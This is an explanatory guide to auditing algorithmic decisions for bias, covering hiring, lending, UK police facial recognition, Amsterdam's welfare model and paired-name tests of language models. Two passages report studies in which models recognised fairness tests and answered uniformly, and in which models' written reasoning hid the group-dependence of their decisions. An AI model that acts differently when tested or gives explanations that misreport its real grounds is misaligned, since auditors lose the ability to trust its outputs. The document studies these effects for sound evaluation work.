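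Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to the models that had assessed them or other applicants to the same positions. These sets averaged 145 models, compared with the 1.23 that had assessed each person. Applicants drawing at random from their sets needed at least 25 applications to reduce the average risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In the real data, 84% of people made only one application. A recommendation led only to consideration by a human recruiter, not necessarily to an interview.

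### Newer tools and their published audits

Vendors still publish pooled results. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers a model that rates candidates from zero to five stars for a particular role. The company ran the tests itself, and an outside firm, BABL AI, audited the results to comply with New York City's audit law. All the groups passed for 2024 and 2025. The lowest impact ratio was 0.94 among racial groups, for Asian candidates, and 0.88 among combinations of race and sex.

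The published figures give one ratio per group for the whole two years, so an employer cannot tell from them how the model performs for accountants or warehouse staff. The calculation counts a candidate as selected if the score is at or above the overall median. An employer that interviews only people with five stars uses a much stricter cut-off, and its ratio may be lower. The race results cover 15.4 million assessments and leave out 85.6 million because the candidate's race was unknown. Eightfold AI states that the audit does not certify the model as free of bias. The results are useful evidence that the model has no large disparity across all its uses combined, but the pooled pymetrics data would have supported the same statement.

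The pymetrics data end in 2022, before employers began using large language models to read résumés and judge interviews. The finding of one flagged position in ten may not apply to these newer tools, which work very differently. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* argues that they could still produce large disparities, because training a language model does not guarantee that its recommendations validly estimate a candidate's productivity. An employer that buys one of these tools should ask the vendor for selection rates in similar jobs at the cut-off the employer plans to use, then calculate the rates for its own applicants, one job at a time.

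## Testing whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

A lender can count its approvals immediately, but it has to learn what happened afterwards to identify its mistakes. Testing for errors therefore requires a record of the truth to compare with each decision. If that record is less complete or less accurate for one group, the test can find a disparity that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

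### Comparing errors and scores

If the record is good, the tester can calculate each group's true and false positive rates and compare them using the same significance tests as for selection rates.

To check calibration, the tester sorts people into bands by score and compares outcomes within each band. Suppose 100 applicants from each group score between 60 and 69, and 70 from group A repay but 55 from group B. The score then overstates B's chances, although with groups of this size, a 15-point gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce. Wide bands can mislead, because B's applicants may cluster near 60 and A's near 69.

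An error rate also depends on its denominator. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live facial-recognition cameras in London produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The ten errors are 0.5% of the alerts but about 0.0003% of the faces scanned. Neither percentage shows whether the errors fell evenly across groups.

As with arrests, the record may also depend on how thoroughly someone investigated. A welfare office that checks one group more closely will find more mistakes in that group, and a model that flags the group more often will seem accurate.

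### The outcomes a lender never sees

The invented lender doesn't have the full record that the earlier tables assumed. It sees repayment only for people it approved:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 216 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 24 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 160 |

The default rate among borrowers is 10% in both groups. To calculate the true positive rate, the lender also needs to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which it cannot observe. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision being tested determines which outcomes are recorded. If the lender left refused applicants out of the calculation, it would seem to have approved 100% of the applicants who would repay in each group.

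The easiest partial remedy is to calculate bounds. If all 160 refused applicants in B would have repaid, the lender approved 216 of 376 good borrowers, or 57%. If none would have, it approved 100%. The range for A is 78% to 100%. The gap could therefore be as large as 43 points in A's favour or 22 points in B's, a range too wide to be much use.

Applicants below the threshold would probably repay no more often than borrowers just above it, and assuming this narrows the bounds. If 60% of the borrowers just above the threshold repay, at most 96 of B's refused applicants would have repaid, so B's true positive rate is at least 69% and A's is at least 86%. But the assumption may fail if the model ranks B's applicants badly, which is one of the faults the lender is looking for.

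Random approvals give better evidence. Suppose the lender randomly picks 40 people from each group whom it would have refused, and lends to them. Sixteen from A repay, and six from B. At those rates, about 80 of all A's refused applicants and 24 of B's would have repaid, so the estimated true positive rate is 90% in both groups. But with only 40 people sampled from B, its rate could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 96%.

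The lottery is also expensive. If the lender makes $1,000 on each good loan and loses $5,000 on each default, the lottery costs $268,000, nearly two thirds of what the lender earns on all 1,400 applicants. Smaller loans would reduce the cost. In other settings, the burden falls on the people being tested. For example, a welfare office can investigate a random sample of applications that its model did not flag, but the investigations will trouble many people who did nothing wrong.

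Where people make the final decisions, differences between lenient and strict reviewers can partly replace a lottery. Suppose two loan officers each receive 200 applicants from B at random. The strict officer approves 120, of whom 12 default, and the lenient officer approves 140, of whom 28 default. The lenient officer's 20 extra loans brought 16 extra defaults, so only about 20% of the applicants whom the lenient officer would approve and the strict one would refuse repay. This estimate is valid only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. It also doesn't cover applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses. A lender with a fully automated system can make a similar comparison if it has changed its approval threshold, provided that its applicants and the economy did not change at the same time.

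### Why equal default rates can mislead

An outcome test uses data only on accepted applicants. The idea is that if a lender demands more of B than of A, it will accept only B's safest applicants, so its borrowers from B should default less often. Here borrowers from both groups default at a rate of 10%, so the lender passes.

The test is flawed because it compares average borrowers, whereas a lender's standard determines the riskiest borrower it will accept. Suppose 600 of A's 800 borrowers have a 4% risk of default and the other 200 have a 28% risk, which gives 24 + 56 = 80 defaults. B's 240 borrowers all have a 10% risk, which gives 24 defaults. But the lender refused 20 applicants from B whose risk was 20%, while lending to 200 people from A whose risk was 28%. The lender held B to a stricter standard and still passed the test. These figures are also consistent with equal true positive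 rates of 90%, in which case comparing those rates would not reveal the double standard either.

The test can also wrongly suggest that a lender is biased. If the lender accepted anyone with a default risk of up to 28%, and B's borrowers were 100 people at 4% and 140 at 28%, B's default rate would be 18%, compared with A's 10%. This would suggest that the lender favoured B, although it applied the same standard to everybody.

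A better test compares people at the margin, such as borrowers who scored just above the threshold or the extra borrowers a lenient officer accepted. These groups are usually small, so the test needs more data than a comparison of averages.

### The UK police face search

A laboratory can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using a test for which it already knows every answer. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes such a test of the software, made by the German company Cognitec, that UK police use to search the Police National Database. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the results that December, reports around 25,000 searches a month.

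The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, split roughly equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches the database contained another picture of the volunteer, so a correct match was possible. Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers with no picture in the database, so any match was false.

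The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the images that score above a threshold. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would also have returned somebody when the right person was absent. The table shows the results with thresholds, all as percentages of searches. The last six columns break down the false matches by the group of the person in the submitted picture.

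| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
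| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was much higher for women (9.9%) than for men (0.4%), a difference that can't be seen in the combined rate.

Whether the disparity grows as the threshold falls depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. From 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the rates for Black and White women widened from about 10 percentage points to 57, but the ratio of those rates fell from about 100 to 5. The ratio of 100 is very uncertain because White women account for roughly 800 of the searches, so a rate of 0.1% represents about one false match. The rate for Black women is less uncertain, at somewhere between 5% and 15%.

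At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed the right person in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for White volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. At 0.85 it missed the right person in about 3% of searches for both Black and White volunteers, and false matches were rare in every group. On these photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would remove nearly all the false matches and lose only 1.6% of the correct ones.

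A false match mainly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble the person in the submitted picture. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the harm to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be the top candidate in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women would be 9% of those candidates, but were only 1% of the arrests used. White men would be 29% of the candidates and were 69% of the arrests. The actual shares will differ because the real database is not evenly balanced between groups.

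The volunteers' photographs were also sharper than much CCTV footage, and the test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one. A bigger database creates more chances for a false match. The laboratory did not test the officers who check the results.

### How the police responded

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024, more than a year before the public learned of the bias. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

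This loss is far larger than the laboratory's results would suggest, probably in part because real pictures are worse. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but the two percentages don't show how many. To judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to count how many potential matches at each threshold were the right person.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office states that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences in false matches were large. The same summary describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", a claim that is hard to assess while the setting is secret. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National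 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the UK's data protection regulator learned of the problem only the week before.

Human checks do not reliably stop a false facial recognition match from becoming an arrest, even though officials defend the technology by saying that trained staff check every match. In January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer, for a burglary 100 miles away and held him for about ten hours. Choudhury told Wilding and Booth that the suspect on the CCTV footage looked about ten years younger (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology" but said officers had made their own visual comparison. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026)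 describes a Black man whom South Wales Police wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list of suggested matches. Neither case can show that errors fall more heavily on one group.

The police inspectorate reached a similar view in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report on the inspection, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

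The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that the replacement has accurate settings "at which there is no significant demographic variation in performance". This is encouraging, but a test with a few hundred volunteers can miss small differences. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promised a law on police use of the technology and a new independent body to enforce standards.

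### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to make its Smart Check model fair, and published enough for outsiders to see why it failed. The model scored welfare applications on how likely they were to deserve investigation, using 15 inputs that did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

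Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

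The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row so that needless investigations would fall evenly on the two groups. That measure is also practical because it requires knowing the truth only about the people the model flags. By the same measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The existing process, in which staff picked cases by hand, had different biases. It wrongly selected women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

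The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that errors on some cases counted more than errors on others during training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This raised the scores of Western applicants relative to non-Western ones, and the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal. However, the gap in the last row of the table grew substantially, and so did an existing gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

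From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the system.

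There were too many investigations because the threshold suited the training data, where more than half the cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Staff had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work, so the threshold was too low for live applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds it harder to explain why the bias reversed, changing who was wrongly flagged. The reweighting may have overcorrected once the mix of applicants changed, and chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. The labels themselves were doubtful, because the city admitted that its staff's judgements of who deserved investigation were subjective.

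The city could not release individual records under data protection law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the totals. When it repeated parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce all the earlier results. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern, which matched the city's internal reports.

### Monitoring after launch

Smart Check passed its fairness test before the pilot and failed during it, so one good result does not show that a system will stay fair. Populations change for ordinary reasons. If a factory that employs mainly people from group B closes, borrowers from B may start to default more often at every score, and a calibrated model will then become miscalibrated even though nobody has changed it.

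How often to test depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. The lender can check selection rates every month, but a default may take a year or more to appear. Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier warning. The lender should compare loans of the same age, because if B's share of lending is growing, its loans will be newer on average and borrowers will have had less time to miss payments or default.

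It also depends on how many cases the lender has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance test, a tester needs about this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |
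| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

Only people who would repay count towards the sample size for a true positive rate. To detect a gap of five points, the largest its own record allows, the lender needs 680 good borrowers from group B, or about 1,140 applicants, since 60% of them would repay. If 400 people from B apply each quarter, this takes more than eight months, even if the lender knew whether the people it refused would have repaid. When testing software on faces, several photographs of one person count for less than photographs of the same number of different people, because the software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same face.

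Testing one model repeatedly produces false alarms, just as testing many jobs does. A lender that runs 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can look more closely after one bad month and act after two in a row.

Some events should trigger a review even if none is scheduled: a new version of the model, a different threshold, a new source of applicants, a new use, or a credible complaint. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live facial-recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. In Choudhury's case, by contrast, an officer wrote that there was no need to raise the matter for "wider organisational learning" because a strategic review was already under way. If staff do not pass on such cases, the organisation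 will undercount its errors.

A review also needs someone with the authority to act on it. Before its pilot, Amsterdam promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it would decide afterwards whether the new way of working was better for residents. It did not continue after the pilot. The police chiefs had no such commitment to cite when forces asked for the old threshold back. Before launch, a lender should name the person who can suspend its model, because once staff depend on the model they will have reasons to keep it running.

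## Testing a system from outside

The tests described so far use the operator's own records, which journalists, researchers and rejected applicants rarely have. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that many hiring systems are closed to independent researchers, and that developers who claim to reduce bias offer little evidence of how they do it. Outsiders can still request records, pool the results real people received, or send the system invented cases.

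### Requests, donations and test accounts

Outside testers can use public-records laws to get data from public bodies. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS scores this way, and Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district for *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). These laws mostly don't cover private companies, but EU data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A person refused a loan may find a wrong income figure in that copy, though it won't show how the lender treated anyone else.

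Pooling many people's files gets around this. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their records from Schufa, the country's main credit bureau, and donate them for analysis. But because people decide for themselves whether to donate, donated data can exaggerate a disparity, just as unanswered surveys can hide one. Suppose 20% of the invented lender's refused applicants from group B donate their decision letters because they suspect discrimination, while 5% of all other applicants donate theirs. The approval rate in the donated letters would be 80% for A (40 of 50) and 27% for B (12 of 44), although B's true rate is 60%.

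A test account is a user profile that a researcher creates to see what a website shows it. Chien and colleagues list a complaint in which the group Real Women in Trucking alleges that Meta's advertising algorithm targeted job applicants by gender and age. To test for targeting by gender, a researcher might open 50 accounts registered as women and 50 as men, run the same searches at the same times and record the job advertisements. Even identical accounts see different advertisements, so the researcher must compare the difference between the two groups with the variation within each group.

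### How a paired test works

In a paired test, also called a correspondence experiment, the tester submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the absolute gap at about 3.2 percentage points, which is small because callbacks were rare for everyone.

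The tester first chooses the signal, usually a name. A test with only two or three names per group may measure reactions to those particular names, so Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used at least 670 full names for each racial or ethnic group. The tester should also check that the signal works. When Gaebler and colleagues asked language models to state the race and gender of their invented applicants, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues ran a similar check, and models identified the Black versions almost every time but the White versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A gap between those versions is therefore partly a gap between Black applicants and applicants of unknown race.

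Next, the tester makes everything else equal. Gaebler and colleagues removed mentions of husbands, wives and ethnic background that might contradict the new name, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. Each résumé should also appear under names from every group. In a side experiment reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) seemed to find a large penalty for Black names when they reworded the instructions, because those names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 points to −0.01.

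Adding a version with no name helps to distinguish a penalty for one group from a bonus for the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models scored a résumé lower when it carried any name, while others scored it higher.

Only the pairs with different outcomes reveal a preference. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 pairs to an employer's screening model:

| | Black-named version passes | Black-named version fails |
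|---|---|---|
| White-named version passes | 560 | 40 |
| White-named version fails | 20 | 380 |

The model passes 600 White-named applications and 580 Black-named ones, a gap of two percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of split pair, b = 40 and c = 20:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 60 = 6.0

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ordinary z-test, which ignores the pairing, would give only 0.9 and fail to detect the gap.

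The number of pairs needed depends on how often they split. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g when a share d of pairs split, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × d / g²

If 6% of pairs split, meaning the two applications get different outcomes, detecting a two-percentage-point gap takes about 1,200 pairs and detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,700. A rejected applicant who reapplies under another name and succeeds has only one split pair. This is weak evidence of bias, because some pairs split in each direction even when average outcomes are equal.

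Some splits are also noise, because a language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Testers can measure this noise by sending some applications twice under the same name. Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each job advertisement. They calculated their margins of error from the 6,006 advertisements instead of the 24,024 pairs, because pairs that share an advertisement are not fully independent.

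### The effect of a name and the effect of a race

Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. If a model scores "Emily" above "Lakisha", the tester knows that the name changed the result but not which association was responsible. Using names with similar class associations reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The distinction matters to someone trying to fix the model, though it may matter little to the rejected applicant.

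Combining several signals makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The researchers then retested four of the models on 300 résumés, using the same descriptions in the male and female versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the stereotyped descriptions, which real women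 may or may not use in their résumés.

The effect of a name is also much narrower than the effect of race on a person's chances. Race can influence where someone lives, which school they attended and who offered them their first job, all of which a paired test holds constant.

### What tests of recent language models found

A September 2026 test by Vohra and Ravikiran found that names had no reliable effect on the judgments of five recent models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers took 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and attached names signalling four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after a correction for multiple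 tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers planted artificial disparities in the medical rankings to check how small a gap they could detect. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. In the hiring ratings, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than White names, a difference that would have counted as significant without the correction. The results are good evidence against large name effects under these conditions, but they don't rule out small ones.

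Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in June 2026, using many more pairs. In each trial, they gave a model a real entry-level job advertisement and one invented candidate, and the model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer a telephone interview. The table shows results for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

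| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap, although two of the nine results would not remain significant under a strict correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of the bias shifted because of developers' later training, which is meant to make models behave acceptably. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one model represents the earlier generation. Qwen3.5, which Vohra and Ravikiran also included, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. This is compatible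 with Vohra and Ravikiran's estimates because those average over five models.

Other work suggests that a preference for women extends beyond American-style résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring exercise. Telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce this preference in any of them, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of it.

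Removing names may be less effective where other details reveal a person's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or White men or women, without changing the qualifications. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. They tended to rank Chinese and White men highest, and Malay and Indian women lowest. When the models compared each résumé with a version without these details, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Asking the models for a short explanation first did not reliably reduce the gap.

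Some hobbies might reasonably affect a hiring decision. For example, membership in a robotics club, which the researchers used as a male signal, suggests technical interest. But in a smaller test with four models, the versions differed only in the stated language, and no job required a particular language. The Chinese-associated version still won most often.

An average gap of zero can also hide decisions that depend on a name in no consistent direction. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries for candidates of different races and sexes. When the name changed, the factual sentences stayed largely stable, but the sentence judging the candidate's fit varied more, occasionally by a lot. In a simulation, this variation made later hiring decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group. In the invented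 test above, 300 split pairs in each direction would give a gap of zero, yet the name would have coincided with a different outcome for 600 candidates. A tester should therefore report the number of split pairs and how many would split through noise alone.

### Why earlier results disagreed

Two studies from 2024 found racial disparities in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan, in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that White names did significantly better than Black names in 85.1% of their tests. Gaebler and colleagues found that most of the eight models they examined rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, and women moderately higher than men.

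The studies used different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers. They added names to 554 résumés, measured how similar each was to a job description, and checked which names appeared in the most similar 10%. Gaebler and colleagues gave conversational models a full application, including interview transcripts, and asked for a hiring score from 1 to 5. Developers train conversational models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, which may affect how they score people. The 85.1% is the share of tests with a significant difference, not the share of selected candidates who were White.

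Wilson and Caliskan's result depended partly on how they chose the names. To reflect the US population, they used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black male names. When they matched the names' frequency differently, the racial gap could reverse. Shorter résumés, in which the name makes up more of the text, produced more biased results.

The age of the models cannot explain everything, because GPT-3.5 favoured White names in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test but minority candidates in Gaebler and colleagues' scoring test, possibly because the versions or the tasks differed. Combining groups can also hide differences. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women, effects that would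 partly cancel if averaged together.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question was another explanation. In an earlier experiment on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or medicine. However, their test allowed models to declare ties, so the reversal could still occur when a model must rank equal candidates.

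### How realistic context changed the results

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that a model can pass a simple paired test and fail a more realistic one. The researchers used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal Black or White men or women. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

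The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates when the added text came from Meta. In Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps reached 12 points across the main experiments and always favoured Black candidates and women.

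Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the gaps, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and the reasoning never mentioned the group in those cases either. An auditor who read only the explanations would have found no sign of bias.

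Editing the models' internal representations worked much better than instructions. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. The difference between the averages gave a direction, u, associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way. They then moved every list to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

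v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the list's position along the direction and b is the midpoint. If texts about White people average 3 and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets the position to 2 for every text and leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

In the four open models that received this edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced gaps between résumés that had no names but mentioned either a historically Black college or a mainly White one. Because the researchers had derived the directions from separate texts, this reduction supports the view that the models were inferring race from the college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. But the edit requires access to a model's internal workings, which most employers that rent a commercial model do not have.

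The experiment covered only one occupational field, two races and two sexes, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. Still, it limits how far anyone can rely on the reassuring results from 2026, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with such prompts. A newer model may well show less bias in a realistic setting, but employers should test it with the exact prompt they plan to use.

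### What outside tests miss

A paired test that changes only names cannot detect other proxies. If the invented lender deletes names before scoring but gives heavy weight to postcode, it passes the test, although its real applicants from B may still do worse. Similarly, Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from their real applications barely changed the ratios between groups' selection rates, and that a statistical model could still predict race and gender from what remained. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models made racist decisions from dialect alone.

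Yu, Park and Moon (2026) address this problem in *PopResume* by generating 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They tested mostly small or older models. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and characteristic, two effects of race or gender worked in opposite directions and cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have missed both.

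An outsider who tests a vendor's model directly does not know the employer's settings, such as its prompt and threshold. Applying to the employer itself includes those settings, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the tester then sees a rejection without knowing whether an algorithm or a person made it. Human review does not necessarily correct a biased recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which the 528 participants followed biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time.

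A vendor can also change its model during a test. If a researcher sends all the White-named applications on Monday and all the Black-named ones on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could create a gap or hide one. Sending both halves of each pair close together, in random order, prevents this. The finding may still be out of date after the next update.

Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the freely worded answers called it a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But a test that always ends in a tie does not show how models choose between different candidates. The researchers therefore mixed names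 across applications of varying quality, which reduced the share of answers that identified a test to 2%. In these rankings, appearing first on the list improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any racial difference they measured.

### Contract terms and researchers' access

Many websites' terms of use prohibit the false accounts or automated data collection that the most useful outside tests require. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to use invented profiles to test job sites for discrimination asked a US federal court whether they risked prosecution. The court concluded that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the federal computer-fraud law. A company can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who collected political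 advertisements from volunteers' browsers, saying the project endangered users' privacy.

Without a legal right of access, companies can decide who checks their systems. Wilson and Caliskan call for more access to proprietary systems and standard ways of evaluating them, and Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to create new routes for independent research. In the United Kingdom, the data protection regulator audited AI recruitment software and made nearly 300 recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks to society. This duty covers LinkedIn but not lenders, or vendors whose screening software runs behind employers' own websites.

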